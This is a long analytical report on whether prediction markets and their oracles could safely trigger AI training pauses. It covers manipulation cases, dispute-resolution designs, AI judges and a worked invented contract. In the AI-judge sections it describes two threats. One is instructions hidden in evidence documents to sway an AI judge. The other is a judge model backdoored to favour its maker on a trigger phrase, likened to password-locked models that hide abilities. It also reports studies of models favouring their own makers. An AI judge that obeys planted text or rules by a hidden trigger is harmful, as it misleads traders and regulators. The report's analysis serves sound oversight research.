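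Earlier experiments had been more reassuring. As Rasooly and Rozzi recount, bets that the economist Colin Camerer placed on racehorses in the 1990s stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and horse races soon produce a result. Traders would have much less reason to correct the price quickly in an AI contract that lasts a year.

Reported trading volume is a poor guide to how hard it is to move a market's price. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) describes Columbia University research estimating that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years was wash trading, in which linked accounts trade with each other without taking real risk. The estimated share ranged from around 60% in December 2024 to 5% the following May. A regulator would learn more by checking how much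 money it would take to move the price by five points, and repeating the check while the trigger was in force.

### The trader who bet on Romney

During the 2012 American presidential election, one trader lost nearly $7 million betting on Mitt Romney on Intrade, the largest exchange for bets on that election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every transaction in the market, covering about 6,300 accounts. They found that the trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks.

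On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's open orders included offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. One trader had placed most of these orders. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71% first had to buy all the contracts offered at or below that price. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a rival exchange, but hardly moved on Intrade for hours.

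Between 7.30 pm and about 9 pm, the trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the prices steady. Other traders could see that Obama's price was higher on Betfair, which gave them a strong reason to buy on Intrade. At one point, filling the trader's orders would have taken just over $100,000, but nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. When the trader withdrew, Obama's price quickly rose to the Betfair level.

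Rothschild and Sethi cannot establish the trader's motive. The trader might simply have believed in Romney, although Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, which was harder for Americans to use. The bets could have been a hedge against losses elsewhere, but the stock market's movements that autumn made this unlikely. The remaining explanation is that the trader was trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier to donors and voters. Whatever the motive, the bets clearly affected the price. In another version of the study, Rothschild and Sethi call the episode a "modestly successful" attempt at manipulation and note that the market's forecasts were still accurate overall.

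That accuracy would have been little help to a decision triggered by price. A rule set to act when Obama's price passed 75% would not have acted for most of the evening. Anyone could have noticed the problem by comparing the two exchanges, because Obama's price had been five to ten points higher on Betfair for months. That comparison may not be possible for a contract on one laboratory's next test, which may trade on only one exchange. The trader's whole loss was about 4% of the $170 million estimate.

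### Refunds make some manipulation nearly free

In a conditional market, a manipulator who succeeds may get a refund, as the earlier example of a 10-cent pause trigger showed. The same can happen when a regulator compares two markets. Suppose both are on whether laboratories will meet an agreed safety standard within two years. Bets in one stand only if the regulator orders a pause, and bets in the other stand only if training continues. After three months, the regulator will choose the option with the higher price. The price is now 30% in the pause market and 20% in the other, so the regulator is on course to order a pause.

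A laboratory that wants to keep training can buy "no" shares in the pause market until the price drops to 15%. With *b* at $1 million, this again takes $693,000. If the price stays there, the regulator rejects the pause and returns the money, so the laboratory loses only the interest, about $7,000 over three months at 4% a year. It faces the larger expected loss of $72,000 only if the manipulation fails, meaning other traders restore the price and the regulator orders the pause.

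The refund also weakens the correctors' incentive. A trader who puts up $194,000 to restore the price can expect to make $72,000 if there is a pause and nothing otherwise. If the trader thinks the laboratory has a 90% chance of avoiding a pause, the expected profit falls to about $7,200, before subtracting $1,900 in interest. One rich trader who could guarantee a pause would still have the full incentive. The problem is worse for many small traders, because each has to bet that the others will join in.

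If the laboratory instead bought enough "yes" shares in the market for continued training to get that option chosen, its overpriced bets would stand. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, analyses this case for organisations that choose policies by their expected effect on the price of a token. In one example, someone proposes that the organisation pay them $1 million for consulting work it does not need. A token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes, but the proposal passes only if the "pass" price is at least 2% higher than the "fail" price. The proposer therefore has to pay $1.02 for tokens worth 98 cents.

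If the proposer loses 4 cents on each token, opponents would have to sell the proposer 25 million tokens to cancel out the $1 million gain. If they sold only 10 million, the proposer would lose $400,000 to gain $1 million. Many holders might dislike the proposal but still want to keep their tokens if it passed. Allowing people to sell tokens they do not own would bring in more opponents, but they would risk trading against a proposer who knew something favourable about the plan.

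A reply to the post argues that this is more of a problem in theory than in practice. Traders who saw an organisation approve one wasteful payment would expect others, so they would lower the "pass" price by much more than the cost of the first. For a proposal that would take 1% or 2% of an organisation's value, the reply's author would discount the token by 5% to 10%. The post's author answers that each proposal faces the same test, so approving one need not make the next more likely. Whoever is right, the reply's argument offers little protection for an AI pause that a laboratory needs to block only once.

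The post also describes a way to move a conditional price without trading. A company that provides a service threatens to withdraw it if the organisation rejects an overpriced contract. Traders rightly lower the "fail" price because the threat is credible. A laboratory could similarly announce that it would move its research abroad if the regulator ordered a pause. If traders believed it, the price in the pause market would fall, and no trader could profit by pushing it back up.

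### Why honest forecasts require some random decisions

Even traders with no outside stake may have reason to lie in a conditional market, as the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company pays experts for improving its forecasts of whether each option would make a profit, and will choose the option with the higher forecast chance.

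| Option | Market forecast of a profit | Last expert's belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

The expert knows the solar forecast is much too high. But if the expert corrects it to 33%, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market, so the expert earns nothing for the correction. The expert can earn more by also claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, voids the false wind forecast and pays for the accurate solar one. The company makes the worse choice because it pays only for forecasts about the option it chooses.

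Chen and colleagues prove that always choosing the option with the best forecast cannot give experts a strict incentive to be honest. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be scored. The company could choose wind 1% of the time even when wind's forecast was terrible, and multiply the payments by 100 in those cases. On average, the expert would then lose more from the false claim about wind than they could earn from the solar correction.

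For AI policy, this would mean occasionally letting a lottery stop a training run that traders considered safe, or continue one they considered dangerous. It would be hard to persuade a legislature to let an apparently dangerous run continue. The sponsor would also have to fund the larger payments. With a 1% lottery, a market maker that normally risked $693,000 might have to put up $69 million.

The lottery also would not deter a laboratory with a large outside stake. Random decisions with properly adjusted payments would restore the expected loss of $72,000 in the example above. That may keep a small trader honest, but the laboratory would still gain at least $170 million by avoiding a pause. Chen and colleagues assume that experts do not care which option the decision maker chooses.

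Teschner and colleagues tested whether people exploit the refund in practice. They told online participants how many black balls were in each of two urns, then had them trade on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. An automated decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball, chose between the urns. Under one rule, it always drew from the urn with the higher price and voided the other market. Under another, it usually did so but sometimes chose the lower-priced urn.

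In the first experiment, 398 participants each traded alone. When the price determined the choice, the worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when there was no choice to influence. Adding randomness to the choice barely changed the prices, but it raised the share of wrong choices to 40.2% because the decision maker sometimes ignored a correct price. A lottery that overruled the market less often would have caused fewer wrong choices.

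The second experiment paired 186 participants and gave them a time limit. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation, even when a false price would have been profitable. A participant who lowered the price of the better urn now risked having their partner raise it again. Teschner and colleagues conclude that the refund problem matters less than the theory suggests, and that following the market without a lottery gives better decisions.

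This is good evidence that the incentive in the solar example is hard for ordinary traders to exploit. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI laboratory could exploit it, because the participants earned about $2.50 each and had no interest in which urn won. They also knew the exact contents of the urns, so a trader correcting the price could recognise a false one immediately, while traders in an AI market could not be so sure.

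### Whether conditional prices show what a pause would do

Even honest conditional prices can mislead, as the coin experiment showed. For AI, the bias could make a useful pause look harmful.

Suppose half of new models are dangerous. With a dangerous model, the chance of a disaster is 20% if training continues and 10% if it is paused. With a safe model, the chances are 2% and 1%, so a pause halves the risk either way. Officials will see secret test results after trading closes, and everyone expects them to pause only if the model is dangerous. Traders will then put the chance of disaster at 10% if there is a pause and 2% if there isn't. The prices are accurate, but a regulator who compared them directly would conclude that pausing makes a disaster five times as likely.

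A proposer can create the same problem on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of securing a partner. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partner and $100,000 without, so on average it loses $280,000. If the news about the partner will arrive during trading, the proposal is most likely to pass when the news is good, and the "pass" price reflects that. The proposer can therefore make a poor plan look profitable by submitting it before the news.

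Hanson's remedy is to fix the time of the decision in advance. In the AI example, this would remove the bias only if traders learned the test results before trading closed. Officials could publish the results when they are safe to share, but they may have good reasons to keep a dangerous result secret.

Dynomight, who designed the coin experiment, proposes another lottery, which the forum post adopts. The decision maker usually follows the market's recommendation and cancels all the bets, but sometimes decides at random and lets the bets stand. Traders can then make or lose money only when the choice didn't depend on new information, so the prices should reflect the effect of the decision itself.

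The weakness is that traders have little incentive to correct prices. Suppose the bets stand in 5% of cases, and half of those lead to a pause. A trader correcting the pause market in the earlier example would collect only 2.5% of the time, which cuts the expected profit from $72,000 to $1,800, slightly less than the interest on the $194,000 the trader has to put up. The sponsor would need to offer much larger bets to make correcting the price worthwhile. The two sides agree that conditional prices can fail to show causes, but disagree about whether careful timing is enough or decisions must be random.

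### What MetaDAO's record shows

Most of the practical evidence comes from MetaDAO, a crypto organisation that has used futarchy since November 2023. It judges each proposal by its expected effect on the price of its token, META. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading normally lasts three days, and the proposal passes if the average "pass" price is at least 3% above the average "fail" price.

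The averages give each moment in the three days equal weight, so moving them at the last minute is expensive. To raise a three-day average by 3% by trading only in the final hour, a trader would have to more than triple the price. But the average reacts just as slowly to real news on the third day. It also gives little protection against a trader who starts early, if others leave the price uncorrected for as long as they did on Manifold.

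The security firm Neodyme reviewed MetaDAO's market maker in April and May 2024. Its *Security Peer Review* lists a low-severity problem in which the average kept accumulating after a proposal's trading period had ended. MetaDAO accepted the problem rather than fixing it. A regulator would need to freeze the average at the deadline, or the parties could argue about which figure triggered the decision.

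MetaDAO's traders have defeated at least one serious attempt at manipulation. A trader called Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of META from the organisation at less than the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, as saying that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to sway the markets, much of it on buying in the "pass" market. Other traders responded quickly, and the proposal failed.

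The founder has an interest in telling the story as a success, but the result supports Hanson's argument. Hawkins offered to buy tokens for more than they were worth if the proposal passed, and people sold to him. The episode is less encouraging about whether such attempts can be deterred. Trades in the "pass" market are reversed when a proposal fails, so Hawkins should have got back most of what he spent there. He could afford to spend five times the value of the purchase because he stood to lose little if the proposal failed.

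Traders have also rejected larger proposals. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* reports that in February 2024 they turned down an offer from the investment firm Pantera Capital to buy MetaDAO tokens. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* describes a later plan to sell two venture capital firms $3 million of META each, at 30% to 40% below the market price. The sale would have more than quadrupled MetaDAO's cash reserves of about $1.8 million, but traders rejected it because they judged the discount too large.

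These were real decisions, and the markets seem to have protected token holders from bad deals. But the decisions suited the method unusually well, because anyone could see that a 30% discount would hurt existing holders, and the token's price gave an immediate measure of success. No token's price measures whether an AI pause has made the public safer. The largest of these proposals was worth $6 million, and the lowest estimate of what a laboratory might gain by avoiding a pause is more than 28 times that, so MetaDAO's traders have not faced an opponent with that much reason to keep buying.

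## Choosing who rules, and the safeguards around them

The designer of an AI trigger can choose who rules on the outcome. UMA's token vote is one option, but its record on ambiguous contracts makes it a weak candidate for judging whether an AI has reached a capability threshold. The designer could instead use an exchange's own staff, a public authority, an AI model or a random jury. Kleros, a crypto-based arbitration service, draws its jurors at random from people who have deposited its token.

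### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | Who could influence it | How it corrects errors | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange operator, such as Kalshi | Owners, staff, large customers and sponsors | Internal committee, then complaints or a lawsuit | Usually hours or days | Staff time for every market |
| Augur | Large token holders | Rising bonds, then a split into rival versions | One to three weeks, or about four months with a split | Bonds, fees and a valuable token |
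| Random jury, as in Kleros | Large token holders, or anyone who can find the jurors | Appeals to larger juries | Days, or weeks with appeals | Jurors' fees, which rise with each appeal |
| Token vote with a trusted review | Large token holders, then the reviewer | Reviewer punishes false votes | Days | Voters' rewards, idle deposits and the reviewer |
| Regulator, court or expert panel | Governments, lobbyists, past and future employers | Appeals and new hearings | Weeks to years | Salaries and legal fees |
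| AI model | Its developer, the author of the prompt, whoever supplies the evidence | A second run or a human appeal | Minutes | As little as half a cent per ruling |

An exchange can rule quickly because nobody has to organise a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how Kalshi's operations team checks each outcome against sources named in advance and passes unclear cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Customers know whom to blame for a bad ruling, and a regulator can examine the company's records. But the ruling depends on one company, which a laboratory might sponsor or invest in. A false "no" on an AI threshold would damage the exchange's reputation, but most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers.

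Augur does without a company. Whoever creates a market names a reporter, who has three days to stake tokens on an answer. Other people then have a week to challenge it by staking tokens on a different one. If *A* is the total already staked on all answers and *S* is the amount already behind the challenger's answer, the challenge needs a bond of

*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*.

If the reporter stakes 0.01% of all tokens, the first challenge requires a stake of 0.02%, the second 0.03% and the third 0.06%, and the stake doubles each time after that. The leading answer always has twice as many tokens behind it as its rival, so its backers earn 50% if it becomes final. Honest traders therefore have good reason to oppose a false answer.

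In this example, the ninth challenge passes the 2.5% limit at which Augur splits. Nine weekly rounds and a 60-day split take about four months. A laboratory that only wanted to delay a true ruling would have to pay for five of the nine challenges, or about 5.1% of all tokens. Any split would also freeze every other unresolved market on Augur, so a dispute over a football match could delay a ruling on an AI model.

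Peterson and colleagues calculate that the split is safe if the total value of Augur's tokens is at least 7.5 times the bets on the platform. They assume that honest holders move 20% of the tokens to the true version, that tokens in a false version become worthless, and that bets elsewhere that copy Augur's rulings add up to at most half the amount bet on Augur. An attacker could then win up to 1.5 times the bets on Augur but would have to lose a fifth of the tokens, and 1.5 ÷ 0.2 is 7.5.

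They concede that nobody can measure bets placed elsewhere. A laboratory's outside stake is just as hard to measure. On the same assumptions, a stake of $170 million would require tokens worth another $850 million. If honest holders moved more than half of all tokens, no attacker could win at any price, but a rich attacker might already have bought that half.

In 2026, a market on NASA's Artemis II Moon mission set off a public test of the split. The Defiant's promotional article *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* calls this test the Moon Fork. A Moon mission is an easy case because anyone can check what happened. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, a proposed redesign would auction new tokens after a split, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. This would make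 attacks more expensive, but holders would still need to recognise the false answer.

That is a problem for questions that honest people disagree about. A participant in *Cryptoeconomic oracles*, a thread on an Ethereum research forum, points out that Augur's questions usually have a clear answer, while reasonable jurors at Kleros will often disagree. If Kleros used a split, unsure holders might refuse to commit their tokens to either version, and an attacker could win with less than 51% of the tokens. A dispute over whether a laboratory's safeguards are "adequate" looks more like the disputes at Kleros than those at Augur.

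Kleros selects jurors at random, with a juror's chance of selection rising with the number of tokens they deposit, and each appeal goes to a jury with twice as many members plus one. An attacker with 20% of the deposited tokens has about a 10% chance of filling most of the seats on a jury of three, 3% on a jury of seven and 0.4% on a jury of 15. Appeals help an attacker with 60%, whose chance rises from 65% to 71% and then 79%. Random selection also makes it harder to arrange bribes in advance. After the draw, however, an attacker who can identify the jurors needs to bribe only two to control a jury of three.

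Liu and colleagues would place a trusted reviewer above the token vote. The voters' ruling takes effect at once, but their deposits stay locked, for 48 hours in the tested example. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal. The reviewer can confiscate the deposits behind a false answer and use them to compensate traders, but does not reverse the ruling. This suits bettors, who get paid quickly. But if the ruling determined whether a laboratory could train an AI, the laboratory could cover the voters' losses and keep its permission. Such a ruling would have to remain provisional until the review ended.

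The design sends a question straight to the reviewer if the voters' deposits are too small to make an attack unprofitable. Deposits would rarely be large enough when outside stakes are as large as those estimated earlier, so most of the important AI questions would skip the token vote.

A regulator or court can demand records, question witnesses and reverse an earlier decision. It can also explain how it reads a vague term, which lets outsiders criticise its reasoning. Expert panels are quicker but may have conflicts of interest. In the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* notes that critics have accused these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions. A panel on AI would be hard to staff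 without conflicts of interest, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a laboratory, own shares in one or hope to join one.

### How accurate AI judges are

The same article, by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes replacing human judges with AI. Each contract would name an exact model version and prompt before trading opened, and software would run them after the event. A model holds no bets and cannot take a bribe, and traders could inspect the whole procedure in advance. Hall accepts that someone might plant stories in the sources the model reads or, with enough preparation, in its training data. The article's publisher, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, has a financial interest in the idea.

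Kota tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three models were given the same search results, with up to ten sources per question. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's ruling 83.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model, at 82.4%.

A majority vote of three models of that quality would be right about 91% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, but they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too 77% of the time. A panel of models therefore offers less protection than the same number of independent ones would.

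A version in which the models read one another's arguments before voting again scored only 76.1%. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken models misled the others. The study's counts make this doubtful, because only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap must have been present in the first round.

When all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, as they did on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A platform could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people. Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies, the category most like a contract on an AI laboratory.

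An AI judge that treats missing evidence as a "no" would reward a laboratory for withholding evidence. One contract depended on whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had risen above a certain level. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because no source confirmed the rise.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets, and told them to search only for information from before the final ruling. The best model agreed with that ruling 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. These scores measure agreement with the ruling whether or not it was correct, so a model that endorsed a captured vote would score well. The sample may also include markets that closed on a second, unchallenged proposal, which are likely to be easier than those that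 needed a vote.

The models were much worse at predicting from a contract's wording whether it would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The designer of an AI contract therefore could not rely on these models to find unclear terms before trading began.

People have done better than AI models on ordinary questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket markets, and that a bot built by UMA was right 75% of the time, partly because it often answered too early. Answers that people proposed to UMA were right 98.2% of the time. The samples differ, and the models in all these tests are well behind the best available in December 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

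Better models may still be vulnerable to deliberate deception. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) warns that interested parties may publish misleading evidence or hide instructions to the AI judge in documents it will read. It recommends testing judges on forged and conflicting sources, listing the permitted sources before trading starts, and leaving time for challenges. Hall's plan to lock in the model in advance creates a further weakness, because a laboratory with access to the same model could test versions of a press release until one produced the ruling it wanted.

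*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes an appeal process in which someone who disputes an AI judge's verdict posts a stake, and the judge reconsiders the case in light of the objection. Stakes would have a lower limit to deter frivolous disputes and an upper limit so that rich parties could not dominate. But a model that has misread the evidence once may do so again, so an AI trigger would still need an appeal to a human.

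### When a laboratory's model rules on the laboratory

An AI trigger would restrict the same companies that build the strongest models. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used a preregistered method to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Other models rated how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about other companies. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most possible), the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. The study found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

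The models that rated the answers showed no favouritism, but nobody had told them which company's model wrote each answer. A laboratory's identity would be harder to hide from a judge ruling on its latest test, because the evidence would contain many clues.

Other studies found mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that current types of language model would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about 3.2% higher when the post it was judging tagged Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini showed the opposite bias to Claude's. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, even after accounting for the answers' quality. The bias was small but about as large as the difference between two leading models,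 so it could matter if a laboratory's model graded a test whose result was close to a threshold.

A laboratory could also bias the judge on purpose, for example by training the model to decide in the laboratory's favour whenever the evidence contained a certain phrase. Researchers have similarly trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Using a competitor's model would create the opposite conflict of interest, since the competitor might gain from a pause. A safer choice would be a model with public weights from a developer that the rule did not affect. The regulator could run the model on its own computers, so the developer could not alter it after trading opened.

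### What each safeguard would stop

A designer can add protections against particular attacks, whoever rules. Identity checks stop one person from posing as many voters, and they let a platform exclude judges who have bets on the case. Ast's *The Predictive Path of Justice* similarly suggests limiting a market on arbitration cases to verified legal professionals bound by confidentiality agreements. Identity checks would not reveal a bet placed by a judge's friend or a promise of a future job. Strict recusal rules might also leave so few qualified judges that a laboratory could lobby them all. Experts with conflicts of interest could give evidence in public instead of voting.

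A cap on positions limits how much a trader can win from a false ruling and how far one account can push the price. In the earlier example, moving the price from 30% to 20% took $405,000. Under a $25,000 cap, a laboratory would need 17 people to trade for it, which is an obstacle only if the exchange checks identities. The cap would also restrict honest traders, since six of them would have to trade to push the price back, and it would not reduce the laboratory's outside stake.

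Delays work against attacks that depend on surprise. If tokens counted in the vote only when their owners had deposited them a month before the dispute, an attacker could not borrow them for just a few days, and opponents would have time to notice a large deposit. A patient buyer could still acquire and deposit tokens early. The regulator would also have to restrict the laboratory during the delay, for example by banning larger training runs.

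Appeals correct honest mistakes and require an attacker to win twice. If a laboratory has a 20% chance of capturing each of two independent bodies, its chance of capturing both is 4%. The protection is much weaker if both bodies consult the same experts or answer to the same minister. Requiring a bond to appeal discourages nuisance cases, but a sum that a laboratory would barely notice might stop a university researcher from appealing. The regulator could waive the bond for accredited evaluators.

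Slashing tied to the attacker's gain makes bribing token voters more expensive as the stakes rise, but applying the π/α condition still requires a usable estimate of the outside stake. When a contract is ambiguous, slashing may punish honest voters for an unpopular reading, and cautious people may stop voting.

Using several independent sources would defeat someone who could alter only one map or sensor. It also reduces accidents. a16z crypto describes a contract on when an American government shutdown would end, which depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office did not update its site until the next day, so traders who had picked the right date lost. Extra sources don't help if they share an origin, as when three evaluators all test a weakened model supplied by the laboratory.

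The owner of a source can also keep changing it. Peterson and colleagues imagine a market creator who names their own website as the source and edits it after each challenge, so that some honest voters lose money whichever answer wins. The contract could prevent this by setting a time for the oracle to save a copy of the page.

Long averaging windows make a brief push on the price less effective, but they also delay a real alarm. If the price has stood at 10% for months and bad news raises it to 40%, a 30-day average takes ten days to reach 20%. Long windows give little protection against a trader who starts early, as at MetaDAO.

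Legal penalties can deter people whose outside stake is larger than any deposit could be. To deter a company that would gain $170 million and has a 10% chance of conviction, a fine would have to exceed $1.7 billion. Prison sentences for executives or a ban on training large models might be more practical. Such threats would do less to deter a foreign state or an anonymous trader, and they would not prevent lawful persuasion, such as a laboratory hiring former officials to argue for a narrow definition of "autonomous".

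### Letting the market start a pause but not end one

Under an asymmetric rule, a price or a ruling can start a review or a pause, but only a regulator can end it. Once a pause had begun, a laboratory could not end it by trading or by capturing the market's oracle. The laboratory would still have a reason to keep the price below the trigger beforehand, so the rule removes only part of its incentive to cheat.

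The rule also makes false alarms more valuable to rivals and campaigners. With the same automated market maker and *b* at $1 million, it takes about $118,000 to raise the price from 10% to a 20% trigger. If 10% is the right forecast, the buyer's expected loss is about $37,000. Under the asymmetric rule, the laboratory would have to wait for the regulator to lift the pause, while a rival competed for its customers. If the market could also lift the pause, the laboratory might push the price back down and resume training within days. A campaign group could afford to raise such an alarm several times a year. Prosecutors would struggle to call such purchases manipulation if the buyers sincerely believed that the danger was above 20%.

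How much a rival gains from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. If it starts a two-week review while training continues, the rival gains little beyond some bad publicity for its competitor. If each review cost $2 million and finding a real danger saved $1 billion, the reviews would pay for themselves as long as more than one alarm in 500 was real and the agency had enough staff to take each one seriously. A false alarm that stopped training could cost the laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars. It is therefore safer to let the market start a review and let the regulator decide whether to pause training.

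Limits on alarms could create new loopholes. If the market could start only one review of each laboratory per quarter, a laboratory could provoke one over a harmless model and then begin a dangerous training run. If a pause expired after 30 days unless the regulator renewed it, the laboratory would gain by obstructing the inquiry. Stopping every laboratory at once would remove most of the advantage a rival gets from a false alarm, but would give campaigners even more to gain from one.

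### Whether a trusted reviewer makes the oracle pointless

One objection to a token-vote oracle is that a regulator with a reviewer it trusts could ask that person to decide instead. Liu and colleagues have a good reply for ordinary betting, where token voters can correct premature answers without taking up a reviewer's time. But an AI trigger might need only a few rulings a year, each with a great deal at stake, so a token vote would save little routine work and the objection holds.

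This objection is less convincing as an argument against having a market. Traders can profit by looking for danger before anybody complains, while a reviewer usually waits for someone to bring a case. The law could require an agency to investigate a laboratory when the price reached a set level, even if its officials would rather not. Traders who stood to lose from a false ruling would also have a reason to collect evidence and pay for an appeal.

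Relying on a regulator alone risks regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A laboratory can encourage this by lobbying for friendly appointments, offering officials jobs when they leave and funding the experts they consult, often without breaking any law. A fair assessment has to compare the market with regulators as they are, including their dependence on the companies they regulate.

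Capturing a regulator usually takes longer than buying tokens, and it leaves traces such as meetings, donations and job changes. But the influence can then last for years and affect many decisions without producing a plainly false ruling. Outsiders may never learn that an agency considered opening a review and decided against it, whereas they can count the tokens behind each of UMA's answers. A market trigger would make such a decision harder to hide if the agency had to publish its reasons whenever it cleared a laboratory after an alarm.

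Letting either the market or the regulator start a review would help if they failed independently. A laboratory with a 10% chance of controlling each could then block a justified review only 1% of the time, but rivals with the same chance could force an unnecessary review 19% of the time. Requiring the market and the regulator to agree would swap these figures. Letting either act alone is therefore a reasonable rule for reviews, where a false alarm does little harm, but a poor one for pauses.

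The market would not be independent of the regulator if the contract paid out according to the regulator's decision, because the price would stay low whenever traders thought a laboratory had captured the regulator. A contract that paid out according to an outside evaluator's published findings would avoid this, provided the laboratory chose neither the evaluator nor the model to be tested.

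## A worked review of a market-triggered pause

The laboratory, model and contract in this review are invented. Larkfield, an AI laboratory, is preparing a model called Lark-5. If Lark-5 passes a capability threshold by 30 June 2027, Larkfield must by law stop training larger models for 90 days. Traders can bet on whether Lark-5 will pass by that date, and a ruling that it has passed both settles their bets and starts the pause.

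### The contract

Liu and colleagues recommend reducing ambiguity before settlement through clear wording, named sources, cut-off times and rules for unusual cases. Larkfield's contract is meant to do this.

| Term | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Lark-5 complete at least 60 of 120 unpublished AI research tasks without help by 30 June 2027? Each task takes a skilled engineer about 80 hours. |
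| Model | The most capable version that Larkfield has trained by 1 May 2027, under any name and whether or not it is on sale |
| Source | The score published by an evaluator that the regulator selects and that runs the test on the regulator's computers |
| Attempts | Five per task, with standard programming tools; one success is enough |
| Help | Engineers may restart a crashed machine but may not give hints or edit files |
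| Deadline | The evaluator must finish the test by 30 June and publish the score by 14 July |
| Missing evidence | "Yes" if Larkfield withholds the model or a required record; if the evaluator fails for another reason, a named substitute gets 30 more days |
| Clarifications | None after trading opens |
| Judge | Token voters, token voters with a trusted reviewer, or the regulator |
| Consequence | "Yes" starts a 90-day pause |
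| While waiting | If the score is 60 or more, Larkfield may not begin a larger training run before the ruling; the waiting days count towards the 90 |

The contract is easier to resolve than the example in Abaluck's template because nobody has to decide whether a model caused a disaster. Larkfield cannot avoid a "yes" resolution by publishing late, as a company could under the interpretation Polymarket adopted for Strategy's bitcoin sale. The contract provides for a substitute evaluator because a rival could otherwise force a pause by disrupting the first evaluator's computers.

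The phrase "without help" remains a weak point. Suppose Lark-5 completes 62 tasks, and the logs show that engineers restarted machines during several of them. Larkfield would need to disqualify only three tasks to turn a "yes" into a "no". It could argue that restarting a machine with more memory counted as help.

Detailed terms do not prevent disputes. In early June 2026, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* listed nine disputed markets, including one on an Israeli ceasefire extension, even though that market's terms defined a qualifying announcement and excluded informal understandings. UMA's newest contract for Polymarket allows malformed questions to be filtered out before voting, according to OpenZeppelin, but a properly formatted question can still contain a vague term.

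Naming one source can also give its owner control of the answer. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a bet on activity in wallets that the data company Arkham attributes to Bitcoin's inventor. Under the rules, Polymarket will rely on a consensus of credible sources if Arkham closes permanently, but a transaction doesn't count if Arkham removes the wallet's label. Larkfield's contract should therefore require the evaluator to deposit the tasks and scoring rules with the regulator before trading opens, so that nobody can change them after seeing the score.

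### The $800 million requirement

The review assumes $20 million of open interest, a $500 million outside stake and a 65% corruption threshold. Larger markets exist. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token Voting* (2026) reports $85 million for the Strategy market, but that figure is trading volume, which overstates the money at risk. The assumed outside stake is near the lower end of the earlier estimates for a three-month pause at Anthropic, which ranged from $170 million to $17 billion.

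By the formula derived earlier, the voters' deposits must be worth at least

($20 million + $500 million) ÷ 0.65 = $800 million.

UMA's deposits are worth about $4.1 million. Betmoar's June page showed 19.8 million tokens staked, and CoinMarketCap's *UMA price* listed the token at an all-time low of $0.2051 on 4 December 2026. The requirement is about 197 times the value of the deposits.

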